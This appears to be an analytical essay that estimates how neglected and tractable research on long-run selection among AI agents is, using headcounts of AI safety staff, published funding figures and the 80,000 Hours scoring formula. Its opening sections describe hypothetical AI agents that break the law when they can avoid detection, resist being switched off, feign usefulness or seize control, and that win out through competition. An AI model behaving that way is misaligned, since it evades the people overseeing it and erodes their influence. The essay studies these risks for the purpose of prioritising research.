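# Neglectedness and tractability of work on long-run selection among AI agents

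## What is being compared, and how is the value of extra work estimated?

Selection among AI agents is the process by which AI systems, or organisations that AI systems run, become more common over time because they are better at surviving, copying themselves or gaining resources. Some researchers argue that even if no AI system ever seizes power, enough rounds of competition would leave the world to whichever agents spread best, and that the values that help an agent spread may not be values that people hold. Few people seem to work on this problem. Many more work on preventing sudden, near-term ("acute") catastrophes, such as an AI takeover or an engineered pandemic, and plenty of analysts think the next recruit should join them. Whether those analysts are right depends partly on how bad the effects of selection would be, whether anyone can do much about them, and how much one more person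 adds to a very small field.

### Selection without a takeover

The biologist Richard Lewontin formulated three conditions under which natural selection occurs: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones (inheritance), and some variants leave more successors than others (differential success). These conditions are not specific to genes or living things. In 2023 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI systems will meet all three. He expects them to vary because companies, armies and private users want different things from their agents and will adapt them accordingly. Later systems will resemble earlier ones because developers build new systems by modifying old ones, and even models trained from scratch reuse architectures and datasets that worked before. Some systems will be more successful than others because customers adopt some and drop others, and rival firms copy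 the successful ones.

A small advantage is enough. Suppose that half the agents in some market always obey the law, that the other half obey it unless they can get away with breaking it, and that the lax kind gains 10% more copies in each round of replacement. After one round the lax share has risen from 50% to 52.4%, which nobody would notice. After fifty rounds lax agents outnumber strict ones by about 117 to one. (These numbers are invented.) Biologists write the general rule as the Price equation, which for exact copying is

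Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is a trait, w is the number of copies that an individual leaves, and the bars mark averages. If agents with more of the trait leave more copies, the covariance is positive and the average rises. Human generations take decades. Software generations can be very short, so Hendrycks expects a great deal of selection to fit into one human lifetime.

None of this shows that the outcome will be bad. Web browsers meet Lewontin's conditions too, and when Chrome displaced Internet Explorer most users were better off. Hendrycks therefore also has to show that competition will favour selfish agents, by which he means agents that spread their own traits at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. He argues mostly that constraints put agents at a disadvantage. For example, an agent with the rule "don't break the law" has fewer options than one with the rule "don't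 get caught breaking the law". He also argues that an agent that is awkward to switch off stays in use longer, and that an agent that merely looks useful may sell as well as one that is. This is the weakest part of the argument, because buyers also reward honesty and reliability, at least where they can check for them, and Hendrycks grants that global coordination on an unprecedented scale could restrain the competition.

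In the usual takeover story, an AI system with its own goals deceives its developers, waits and then seizes control. The remedy is to find and fix such a system, or never to build it. Selection can cause harm without one. Each firm that hands a task to a better agent gets roughly what it paid for, but together those choices add up to harm. A developer who builds a scrupulous agent has not solved the problem if less scrupulous agents then take its customers. The distinction is blurry, though, because the agents that Hendrycks expects to win are deceptive and power-seeking, so selection could itself end in a takeover. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the slow accounts, treats them as a new class of scenario and points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

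The most discussed slow account is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, politics and culture. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states have served people tolerably well because they could not run without them. People influence these systems openly, through voting and buying, and also simply by being needed. Both kinds of influence weaken once AI does the work. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for instance, has little reason to care whether its citizens have a say. Losses in one area speed up losses in others, since firms can use economic power to shape policy and opinion. The paper argues that the result could be irreversible and could plausibly include human extinction. It also says that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping this, and that single-system alignment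 (getting one AI system to do what its user or developer intends) would not be enough.

Selection drives a good part of the argument about gradual disempowerment. For example, firms that keep strict human oversight lose ground to firms that do not, which is selection among organisations. But the argument also covers other mechanisms, such as people no longer training for work that they expect AI to take over. Researchers on both topics worry about value drift, a gradual change in the values that guide a society or a population of agents, whether or not anyone chose it or would endorse it. The two topics overlap heavily but differ in the harm at stake, and an analyst who counts the people working on gradual disempowerment will get a different total from one who counts only those working on selection.

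### The formula and the case for small fields

To compare problems this unlike each other, analysts ask about marginal value: the good done by one more person or one more dollar, given what others already spend. According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed the standard method around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, put it in quantitative form in late 2014:

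marginal value = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar)

The brackets stand, in order, for scale, tractability and neglectedness. When they are multiplied, the middle terms cancel and leave the good done per extra person or dollar. The formula is therefore true by definition, and only the estimates that go into it are open to dispute.

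The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours made the method popular. Its *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* measures scale by how good it would be to solve the whole problem, tractability by the fraction that doubling the resources would solve, and neglectedness by how many people or dollars the problem already has. These measures become logarithmic scores, on which a two-point difference means a factor of ten. A problem with 100 full-time staff scores 8 for neglectedness, and one with 1,000 scores 6. A problem scores 6 for tractability if doubling the effort would solve 10% of it, and 4 if it would solve only 1%. Scale can be measured in several ways, including by the reduction in the risk of extinction or the increase in the expected value of the future. Value drift that kills nobody has to be counted through expected value, which the philosopher William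 MacAskill's Surviving and Flourishing model splits into the chance that humanity survives and how well things go if it does. When 80,000 Hours announced this version of its framework, it called the model mathematically clean but admitted that tractability was still difficult to score.

Neglectedness is simple to compute. If N people already work on a problem, one more is an increase of 1/N. Whether that should impress anyone depends on how progress responds to effort, and the usual assumption is logarithmic returns: each doubling of effort solves the same share of the problem, whether the field grows from 10 people to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. Write X for the percentage solved. Then

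X = a ln N, and so dX/dN = a/N

where a is a constant that reflects how hard the problem is. Tractability stays fixed as the field grows, and the value of one more person falls as 1/N.

One argument for valuing each doubling of effort equally starts from ignorance about how much effort a problem needs. Suppose a problem is solved all at once when total effort reaches some threshold, and nobody knows the threshold even to within a factor of ten. The threshold is then about as likely to lie between 100 and 200 person-years as between 1,000 and 2,000. Cotton-Barratt shows that if the plausible range runs from x to y, the chance of success by the time effort reaches z is ln(z/x) / ln(y/x), and each further unit of effort adds 1/(z ln(y/x)). The chance added per unit is therefore inversely proportional to the effort so far.

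Cotton-Barratt gets a similar result for a whole research field, which contains many problems. He assumes that the problems' difficulties range over several orders of magnitude and that harder problems are not, on the whole, more valuable. Once researchers have solved the easy problems, the next batch offers about the same total benefit for ten times the work. The logarithmic rule is only approximate. In one of his toy models, a hundred equally valuable problems each take 5% more work than the one before, and researchers spread their effort over all of them at once. Under the logarithmic rule, an extra unit of work after 1,000 units would achieve a fifth as much as one after 200, but in the model it achieves about a quarter as much. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, reports support for the rule from data on drug approvals, historical progress in research and how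 production costs fall with experience.

Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, concluded that not knowing how hard a problem is rarely changes the estimated value of working on it by more than about a factor of ten. This matters for work on selection because the usual complaint is that nobody knows how to do it. He derived a formula close to the three-factor one. In his fuller account of the derivation, tractability is roughly p / ln(y/z), where z is the effort so far and p is the chance of success by the time effort reaches y. Because of the logarithm, a problem that needs 10,000 times the work done so far is half as tractable as one that needs 100 times. He made exceptions for problems that are probably insoluble, such as building a perpetual motion machine, and problems that nobody could solve soon however hard they tried, such as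 sending people to other stars. Sceptics can argue that work on selection is one of these exceptions, but not knowing how hard it is isn't enough to show this.

Now for some numbers. One count puts the AI safety workforce at about 1,100. Suppose that 50 people work on selection among AI agents. The 50 is a placeholder, chosen to make the arithmetic visible, and no survey stands behind it. If scale and tractability are equal, one more person does 1/50 ÷ 1/1,100 = 22 times as much good in the smaller field. So the smaller field loses only if its scale times its tractability is more than 22 times lower. Other placeholders give very different answers:

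| People already in the smaller field | Good done by one more person, relative to a field of 1,100 | Gap in 80,000 Hours points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 times | 4.1 |
| 50 | 22 times | 2.7 |
| 200 | 5.5 times | 1.5 |
| 500 | 2.2 times | 0.7 |

A 22-fold advantage comes to only 2.7 points (right-hand column). 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking when two problems differ by four points or more, and regards a difference of three points or fewer as more of a close call. Headcount alone would give a four-point difference only if the smaller field had no more than about 11 people. If work on selection is also ten times less tractable, the advantage falls to 2.2-fold, and an analyst who thinks the slow problem is a third as bad as the acute one should then send the next person to the larger field.

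### Objections to the formula, and the replies

The 1/N rule may fail for a field of 50. *A cause can be too neglected* (saulius, 2020) points out that newcomers to a very neglected cause have to build up the knowledge from scratch, found organisations in which everybody is a beginner, and ask for money from people who have never heard of the problem. Before considering these difficulties, saulius, an animal-welfare researcher, had looked into baitfish, fish stocking and rodents fed to pet snakes, and had counted the lack of people working on them in their favour. A comment below the post quotes MacAskill, who thinks that returns follow an S-curve, increasing while people work out where they can contribute at all and diminishing only later. His example was war between great powers, which he thought might matter as much as AI, but when he raised it people asked what they were supposed to do.

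Donny Feng adds that laws, standards and social norms become more effective as more people adopt them. This matters especially for selection among AI agents, because a rule that binds only a tenth of the agents in a market may just let the other nine tenths take over. The S-curve can also make extra work in the larger field more valuable. Feng gives the example of solar power, which attracts enormous investment. He argues that each further dollar still makes earlier ones worth more, because storage and grid connections develop around the panels. Research on acute AI risk could be on the same steep part of the curve, since it already has trained people and working organisations.

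MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, show that the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Let W be the work already done. With linear returns, X = W, every worker adds as much as the last one. The neglectedness term is still 1/W, but tractability, as the formula defines it, now grows in proportion to W and cancels it exactly, so the 22-fold advantage disappears. A high value of 1/W is a reason for extra work only where returns diminish. They suggest "leverage" as an alternative, defined as the ratio of progress per unit of work now to average progress per unit over the whole problem. Leverage falls as a field grows if returns are logarithmic, and stays at one if they are linear. It would be below one in a field still doing its initial set-up work. Cotton-Barratt had also warned that the logarithmic approximation can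 break down near the beginning or the end of a field, and work on selection appears to be near the beginning.

Set-up costs may mean only that one person's work is too small a unit for a funder to evaluate. In the discussion under saulius's post, the commenter MichaelStJules suggested that analysts first fix the size of the investment and then estimate what it would achieve, because set-up costs can use up a small investment but not a large one. This advice is less useful to a single researcher choosing a job.

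Small fields may also be small for a good reason. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which lies behind almost two thirds of ill health worldwide. Very few institutes try to prevent its causes, in part because many scientists think the task is very hard. If all funders shared the same values and information, and moved their money to wherever it did most good, extra money would have the same marginal value in every funded problem and do less good in the unfunded ones. Neglect would then count against a problem. Real funders are nowhere near this ideal, but neglect can still be some evidence, depending on who is neglecting the problem. The general public's indifference to selection among AI agents is hardly evidence that little can be done. The people best placed to take it up tend to work in AI safety already and to care about the long run, so the fact that many of them do something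 else is weak evidence that they see little to be done.

Another objection is that the formula rates causes, while people choose among jobs and projects. The best project in a mediocre cause can easily do more good than a typical project in a good one. 80,000 Hours agrees that comparing interventions directly is sensible where data on their cost-effectiveness exist, but it defends the formula on the grounds that no such data exist for original research or political advocacy. It also says that top performers within a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median. If that is even roughly right, the difference between two candidates for the same job can be much larger than the difference between two fields.

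How broadly an analyst defines a cause matters just as much. Narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, as malaria does compared with global health. If an analyst defines selection among AI agents narrowly, fewer people count as working on it, but the analyst must also reduce the estimate of its scale. Conversely, the field of 1,100 people combines many sub-problems, some of which may have fewer than 50 people each.

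Defenders of the formula accept part of this objection. 80,000 Hours says that returns normally diminish, most likely logarithmically. Increasing returns might occur at very small scales, but they seem more typical of single organisations than of whole problem areas. Defenders also count the value of information. A problem nobody has worked on could easily prove more solvable than people think, and an early attempt that fails still helps others decide where to go next. Even saulius called set-up costs a minor argument that this benefit could outweigh. Nor do set-up costs refute the formula, since they lower tractability, which it already includes. The mistake is to favour a field because it is neglected while assuming it is as tractable as other fields.

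80,000 Hours argues that neglect is a good sign, rather than evidence that a problem is hopeless, when others have bad reasons for neglecting it. One common bad reason is that they don't value what is at stake. On this view, someone who cares about something X times as much as the average person should expect working on it to have X times the impact, by their own values, and 80,000 Hours believes that society greatly undervalues future generations. This is a fair explanation of neglect by governments and ordinary charities, but a much weaker one for AI safety funders, who also care about future generations and still put most of their effort elsewhere.

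The more general defence is that problems differ so much that even bad measurements beat intuition. Global health receives about $300 billion a year and the fight against factory farming under $100 million, a ratio of more than 1,000 that no plausible accounting error would reverse. The two fields compared here do not differ by nearly that much. 80,000 Hours recommends taking the summed scores with "a lot of salt". It also notes that a large group of people should spread over several problems, so the useful question for such a group is how its allocation should change. An analyst could think the allocation should shift towards selection without believing that most of the 1,100 should switch.

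### The 80,000 Hours profile

80,000 Hours has written about this problem without applying the formula to it. Its profile *Gradual disempowerment*, labelled "Exploratory", gives no headcount or score, though it calls the problem potentially very important and says more people should work on clarifying it. The profile includes selection as one possible bad outcome, a future "dominated by fierce Darwinian competition between various digital agents". 80,000 Hours says it is uncertain about how likely the various scenarios are and what anyone could do about them. Its best guess is that people can help most by doing research to understand the problem.

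The same page lists four reasons for thinking the problem less pressing:

- If people avoid the other risks from AI, advanced AI systems will help them deal with this one, so it will be solved by default.
- AI systems that are not actively scheming are very unlikely to contribute to an existential catastrophe, even if they cause some disempowerment.
- There may be no good solutions.
- Gradual disempowerment might not be an existential catastrophe at all, because the future that follows could be good, or nearly as good as the alternatives.

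80,000 Hours attaches no probabilities to these objections, and none of them gives a reason to doubt that the field is small. Doubts about whether disempowerment would lead to catastrophe, or would be one, lower the estimate of scale. A lack of solutions lowers the estimate of tractability. The idea that later AI will solve the problem by default is harder to classify, because it is a claim about help that has not yet arrived. An analyst can subtract that help from scale, counting only the harm it would fail to prevent, or add it to the resources the problem will eventually receive, but doing both would count the same help twice.

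## Which work counts, and how many people do it?

The 22-fold advantage in the earlier example came from comparing 50 people with 1,100. The 1,100 comes from a real count with large errors, but the 50 was made up. To replace it, an analyst has to decide which work belongs to the field, which can change the answer a hundredfold, and then find the people who do that work.

### Three boundaries

The narrow boundary includes only research on long-run selection or value drift among AI agents. Examples include modeling which agents spread when firms copy whatever their competitors use, and testing whether a population of agents keeps its original values over many rounds of copying. A study of whether two negotiating agents keep their promises falls outside the boundary, unless it also examines whether promise-keeping agents become more or less common over time.

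The middle boundary adds gradual disempowerment, cooperative AI and multi-agent safety. Cooperative AI is research on how AI systems can reach and keep agreements with each other and with people. Multi-agent safety covers the harms that arise when many agents, often with different owners, interact, such as when pricing agents learn to collude. These subjects are relevant to selection because they concern the conditions under which agents compete, but researchers can work on them without studying which agents survive many rounds of competition.

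The broad boundary adds alignment, international coordination and academic evolutionary game theory, the mathematics of how strategies spread through a population when the success of each depends on what the others do. There is a case for including all three. Selection can only act on the agents that developers release, and alignment changes what those agents are like. Coordination between states could slow the competition, as Hendrycks grants. Evolutionary game theory supplies many of the tools for studying selection.

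Yet the comparison fails under the broad definition. That definition counts most of the 1,100 AI safety workers as working on both selection and acute risk, so selection can no longer come out as much more neglected. It also includes biologists and economists who have never thought about AI agents, and there seems to be no count of them.

A better approach is to count only a fraction of this indirect help. If 1% of what the 1,100 people do also helps with selection, that equals 11 full-time people, which may be as many as the narrow field has. If the share is 10%, it equals 110, and the specialists are a minor part of the total effort. Nobody has measured the share, which depends mostly on whether selection would still have anything harmful to act on if each system were aligned.

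### Where the 1,100 comes from

The figure comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. McAleese listed every AI safety organisation he could find and estimated its staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so that two half-time researchers count as one. He found 70 technical organisations with 629 FTEs. Of these, 67 were still active in 2025, with 604 FTEs. He also found 49 non-technical organisations, which work on policy, governance and advocacy, with 500 FTEs. The active total is 1,104 FTEs. His estimate for 2022 had been 400.

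For each organisation, McAleese checked the team page, LinkedIn, the organisation's publications and the people associated with it, then made what he calls "an intuitive guess". The total is the sum of more than a hundred such guesses, most of them about groups of ten people or fewer. The largest technical entries are the UK government's AI Security Institute (50), the AI company Anthropic (40) and the evaluation nonprofit METR (31).

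He also fitted curves to the years since 2010. Technical organisations grew by 24% a year and their FTEs by 21%. He gives about 30% a year for the non-technical side, although he fitted a straight line there, which does not have a constant percentage growth rate. If the two sides had kept growing at 21% and 30%, the field would have had about 1,380 FTEs one year after the count.

The growth rates are less reliable than the total. McAleese assigned each organisation its current number of staff for every year since its founding, which gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010. A commenter remembered at most 30 people researching existential risk from AI in 2015, compared with about 50 in the model, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. Overestimating the early years makes growth look slower, so the field has probably grown faster than 21% a year.

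Some of the errors are only bookkeeping mistakes. The research group Apart appeared twice in the first version, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other, and McAleese replaced the two rows with a single entry of 30. The corrected technical table has 69 rows, not 70, but still shows the old total of 645. The non-technical table has 45 organisations and 489 FTEs, slightly fewer than the summary gives. None of these errors changes either total by more than about 3%.

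The people missing from McAleese's count matter more. A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research group, estimated that the center had 18 technical FTEs, while McAleese lists 10. The commenter also said the count omitted many Chinese groups, as well as academics who work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation. McAleese's count also includes some overestimates. It lists 25 FTEs at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a researcher there thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant to governing transformative AI.

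Another commenter tried to estimate the undercount from McAleese's revisions. In 2022 McAleese put the number of technical researchers in 2016 below 50, but by 2025 he had raised that number to above 100. The commenter suggested that McAleese keeps discovering people who have been in the field for years. If that pattern continues, the true number of technical FTEs in 2025 was 50–100% higher than the current figure, or between about 900 and 1,200.

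This inference is weaker than it looks, because McAleese had also changed his model. The old version started every organisation at one FTE and grew it steadily to its current size, while the new one uses the current size throughout. This change raises the figure for 2016 but not the one for 2025. But he had also added organisations, which supports the commenter. Comparing the old model's forecast for 2025 with the new count is a rougher but fairer test. The forecast was 484 technical FTEs and McAleese found 604, or 25% more, though some of the difference could be real growth. An undercount of half is possible, but the revisions alone do not establish it.

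Other estimates are mostly higher and less detailed. In 2023, 80,000 Hours estimated about 400 people, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000, plus a very uncertain 800 in complementary roles. Its *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* (July 2025) estimated that "a few thousand people" were working on major AI risks, not all of them on power-seeking AI. The organisation considers 1,100 a likely undercount because that figure includes only groups that call their work AI safety. It repeated both points in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (February 2026).

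Nobody seems to have published a newer full count. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, told a reader that the organization had commissioned more recent estimates from a superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record), but that these had not come out. He was fairly confident that thousands of people, rather than tens of thousands, were working on misalignment, and said that many other key risks got less attention.

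### Safety staff at the AI companies

Definitions most visibly affect the counts for companies. McAleese lists 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, plus 10 governance FTEs each at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, for a total of 105. When a commenter called the technical figures surprisingly small, McAleese explained that he had looked for teams working full time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. He acknowledged that he could be missing many employees who work on safety some of the time. Another commenter thought that Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people.

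A newer figure is several times higher. In a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) counted about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees, according to a summary of the column in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. OpenAI had roughly 200 of the safety staff and xAI two or three, which leaves about 170 for Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

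The figure of 200 for OpenAI is eight times what McAleese lists for the same company. A few months of hiring could hardly explain the gap, so the two counts probably cover different jobs. Mentat notes that Olson's tally doesn't define "safety", which could mean alignment research, trying to provoke bad behaviour from a model before release, policing abusive users or policy work. Removing scam accounts from a chatbot, for example, is a kind of safety work, but it does little to prevent an AI takeover and nothing to address selection among AI agents.

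Replacing McAleese's 105 with Olson's 373 would raise the estimate for the whole field from 1,104 to about 1,370. That is a substantial correction, but still far short of "a few thousand". Reaching that figure requires adding academics, part-time contributors and organisations that don't use the label.

### Has anyone counted the people who work on selection?

No published headcount appears to exist for selection among AI agents or for gradual disempowerment. The closest figures are in McAleese's technical table, which lists two groups with 11 FTEs between them under "multi-agent alignment" and one group with 2 FTEs under "lock-in risk research". Lock-in is a state in which some values or institutions can no longer be changed for a very long time. These 13 FTEs make up about 2% of the active technical field. McAleese sorted organisations by their main subject, so this figure omits anyone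 who works on these questions at an organisation with a different main subject.

A rough comparison is the neighbouring problem of a small group of people using AI to gain enormous power. In *Extreme power concentration*, 80,000 Hours says it knows of "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" trying to reduce this risk, and fewer who do so full time. That problem is easier to explain than selection and has an obvious villain, so it would be surprising if many more people worked on selection.

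*Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, an earlier summary of views in the effective altruism (EA) community, also reported "very little work" on issues that arise even if AI is aligned, but gave no number. It added that people and money seemed better allocated than in the past and that especially neglected causes had become harder to find. Readers who accept that claim have reason to give slightly less weight to the report of "very little work".

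A writer who now works at Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, gives a much more specific number. The writer says "like twelve people" are working on getting a near-best future, meaning one that achieves most of the value it could have. Elsewhere in the same essay, the writer puts the number at around ten. The writer does not list the people.

An estimate of about ten people is reasonable if it counts only those who would describe this work as their job. McAleese lists 8 full-time equivalents at Forethought alone. Some of their work concerns other subjects, such as AI-enabled coups, but a few people elsewhere presumably share the aim. Under a looser definition the estimate is far too low, because, as the writer concedes, people with other aims often improve the odds too, for instance by campaigning for justice.

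Twelve is also a count of people working on a neighbouring problem, how to reach a near-best future. Humanity could miss such a future without any competition among agents, for example by agreeing on a mistaken view of what makes a life go well. A researcher on selection, meanwhile, may only want to prevent a disaster and have no opinion about the best possible future. An analyst who puts twelve into the formula as the number of people working on selection would therefore be right only by luck.

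### A count from the bottom up

The alternative is to count organisation by organisation. The 80,000 Hours profile built on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues lists four places where people might do relevant research: the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS), Forethought, Coefficient Giving and Rethink Priorities. McAleese's tables suggest several more. The table below shows the staff he lists for all topics. The two columns on the right are guesses at how many of those FTEs fall within each boundary, based on what each group mainly works on.

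| Group | Staff on all topics (FTEs) | Narrow boundary (guess) | Middle boundary (guess) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment of Complex Systems | 5 | 1–3 | 3–5 |
| Forethought | 8 | 0–2 | 2–5 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | 5 | 0–1 | 2–5 |
| Vincent Conitzer's group | 8 | 0–1 | 5–8 |
| Softmax | 3 | 0–1 | 2–3 |
| Formation Research | 2 | 0–1 | 1–2 |
| PIBBSS | 5 | 0–1 | 0–2 |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | not in McAleese's tables | 0–1 | 4–10 |
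| Everyone else | unknown | 1–4 | 10–60 |
| **Total** | | **2–15** | **29–100** |

McAleese's figure of 5 for ACS, the group behind the gradual disempowerment paper, can be checked. PAIR, a camp that Jan Kulveit has directed, describes him on its staff page as the leader of ACS at the Center for Theoretical Study in Prague. The Center's page *Natural and artificial intelligence* names five contributors to the research he coordinates there, which matches McAleese's figure but doesn't show how many of them work full time. The group studies how AI systems interact with each other and with people, drawing on fields such as ecology and network theory, so nearly all its work falls inside the middle boundary, though only part of it can be about selection.

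Forethought has more staff but spreads them over more subjects, including the speed of AI progress and AI-enabled coups. The Center on Long-Term Risk is interested in conflict between advanced AI systems, mainly because it could cause suffering on a vast scale. The two entries labeled "multi-agent alignment" are Conitzer, a computer scientist, and the company Softmax. Their work clearly belongs inside the middle boundary, but the "multi-agent alignment" label alone is no evidence that they study selection over many generations.

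The two remaining groups from McAleese's tables are harder to classify. Formation Research studies lock-in, which is in one sense the opposite of drift, although a long competition could end in lock-in. PIBBSS is in the "interdisciplinary" category, and much of its work may be unrelated to selection.

The Cooperative AI Foundation is missing from both of McAleese's tables, which suggests that a search for AI safety organisations can easily overlook this area. The foundation is active, though. Its 2026 blog announces its first chief executive, a new group of PhD fellows, a memo on governing multi-agent AI, an article on recent safety incidents involving several agents, and a joint funding call with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the British research agency ARIA. The range of 4 to 10 in the table is a guess at the size of the foundation's own staff. The people it funds mostly work in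 universities, so they belong in the last row.

That last row is the weakest part of the count. It covers whatever Coefficient Giving and Rethink Priorities do on the subject, some borderline organisations such as the AI Objectives Institute (16 FTEs in McAleese's table), PhD students, company researchers, and academics with a paper partly on the subject. The 80,000 Hours profile recommends backgrounds in philosophy, history, economics, sociology and political science as well as machine learning, and people with those backgrounds often work in departments where few people would look for AI safety researchers. At the top of the middle range, this row accounts for 60 of the 100 FTEs, so a survey of university groups would improve the estimate far more than rechecking the staff pages.

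The low total adds up all the low guesses and the high total adds up all the high ones. This exaggerates the spread, since the guesses are unlikely to all err in the same direction. About 5 to 10 FTEs is a reasonable estimate for the narrow field. Still, a sevenfold range is hardly excessive, given that the 80,000 Hours estimate for 2023 had a fivefold interval for a much larger field with well-known organisations.

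### What the boundaries do to the comparison

With scale and tractability again held equal, one more person has 11 to 38 times as much effect under the middle boundary as in the larger field of 1,100 people, and 73 to 550 times as much under the narrow boundary. On the 80,000 Hours scale, these are leads of 2.1 to 3.2 points for the middle boundary and 3.7 to 5.5 points for the narrow one. The placeholder of 50 is a fair guess for the middle boundary.

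So only the narrow boundary can produce the four-point lead that 80,000 Hours wants for a confident ranking, and even then not if the field's size is near the top of its range. An analyst who chooses the narrow boundary must also estimate the stakes without counting the rest of gradual disempowerment or the damage that agents do each other in ordinary dealings.

Using 3,000 people for the larger field, in line with "a few thousand", would nearly triple all of these ratios, but the smaller field should then be counted just as generously. The increase from 1,100 to 3,000 comes from including academics and part-timers. Their counterparts in multi-agent systems are probably even easier to miss, because fewer of them call their work AI safety. The ratios stay the same if both counts are too low by the same factor. But the absence of the Cooperative AI Foundation suggests that the smaller count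 is further off, in which case the true advantage is lower than calculated.

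## How much money goes to it?

Money is a second measure of neglect, and it should be easier to count than people because many funders publish their grants. The published figures for AI safety as a whole are usable, though they mix money already paid with money promised for later years. Selection among AI agents has only a few identifiable grants, plus some funders who might be interested.

### The total for AI safety

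The fullest overview of AI safety funding is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform where donors fund projects directly. The bulletin, last updated on 1 November, lists what 13 funders gave in 2025 and what they will probably give in 2026. The amounts add up to about $0.57 billion for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026.

| Funder | 2025 ($m) | Expected in 2026 ($m) | Main basis for the 2026 figure |
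|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Post by a staff member |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimate from announced plans |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Hiring materials, since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Stated plan and job advert |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 | Job advert |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Forecast for its first round |
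| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communication |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 | Mixed |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** | |

Some figures in this table are much more reliable than others. The Survival and Flourishing Fund names every organisation it recommends and the amount. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, said on a page for job applicants that it aimed to direct $200 million in 2026, but has since taken the page down. Manifund was told privately that the figure for the Tactical Opportunities Fund was $40 million, but the estimate in Manifund's own grants database is $25 million.

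About $370 million of the 2026 total, or a fifth, appears in the funders' own grant lists and running totals. Coefficient Giving accounts for nearly half of the rest. Its public database shows $287 million for 2026 so far, but omits some large grants, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and more than $70 million for the research lab Redwood Research. Adding the large grants that Coefficient Giving has announced elsewhere brings the publicly reported share to about a third.

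Double counting is a smaller problem. Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes its own grants, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, also gave $29 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and may give up to $10 million through Lightcone Commons. Even if all of this money is counted twice, the repeats come to roughly $53 million, or 3% of the total.

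The $1 billion that Manifund's table gives for Coefficient Giving is about right for AI alone. In a hiring post in May, Coefficient Giving (2026) said it was allocating about $1 billion across AI safety and catastrophic biological risks together, but by September the plan had grown. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts commitments for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion expected in 2026. Biosecurity is a separate item, at more than $150 million so far this year.

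Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is the amount it has committed, though, and many of the grants last several years. Redwood's money covers two years, and a $68 million grant to the research group Epoch AI covers three, which is about $23 million a year. If Coefficient Giving's commitments last two years on average, the $1 billion pays for only about $500 million of work a year. Commitments did jump from 2025 to 2026, but the amount of work done in 2026 will not have tripled.

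Some of the money also goes to things that few people would call AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation's programme includes biological and cyber resilience and the effects of AI on young people, and the foundation has not published a list of the grants. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to deploy up to $100 million, but according to Impactpool's *Macroscopic Ventures*, this includes investments as well as grants, and animal welfare as well as AI. The table also leaves out some safety spending, including what AI companies and governments spend on their own safety staff and the $250 million of computing that the chipmaker Nvidia has promised over five years for research on the safety and security of AI agents in the UK.

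### The $10 million call

The largest identifiable sum for multi-agent safety is a joint funding call that opened in June. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced up to $10 million with Schmidt Sciences (the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt), the Cooperative AI Foundation, the British research agency ARIA and Google.org, Google's charitable arm. It asked for proposals on four topics:

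- realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces and simulated ecosystems
- the science of agent networks, including how collective abilities emerge and how networks fail
- the protocols that agents use for identity, reputation and commitments
- ways to monitor populations of deployed agents and limit the harm they do together

The Cooperative AI Foundation's call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, let applicants ask for up to $300,000 for exploratory work, or $300,000 to $1 million for larger projects, over one to two years. The whole sum would pay for ten awards of $1 million or 33 of $300,000. Reviewers ask, among other things, whether a market failure makes it unlikely that companies will solve the problem themselves. Work on selection fits that criterion, since the worry is that each company's incentives point the wrong way. But the call excludes research aimed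 at advocating particular policies or laws, so it cannot pay for a campaign to regulate which agents may compete.

Applications closed on 8 August, and the partners promised decisions in the autumn. They had announced no awards by 1 November, according to Manifund.

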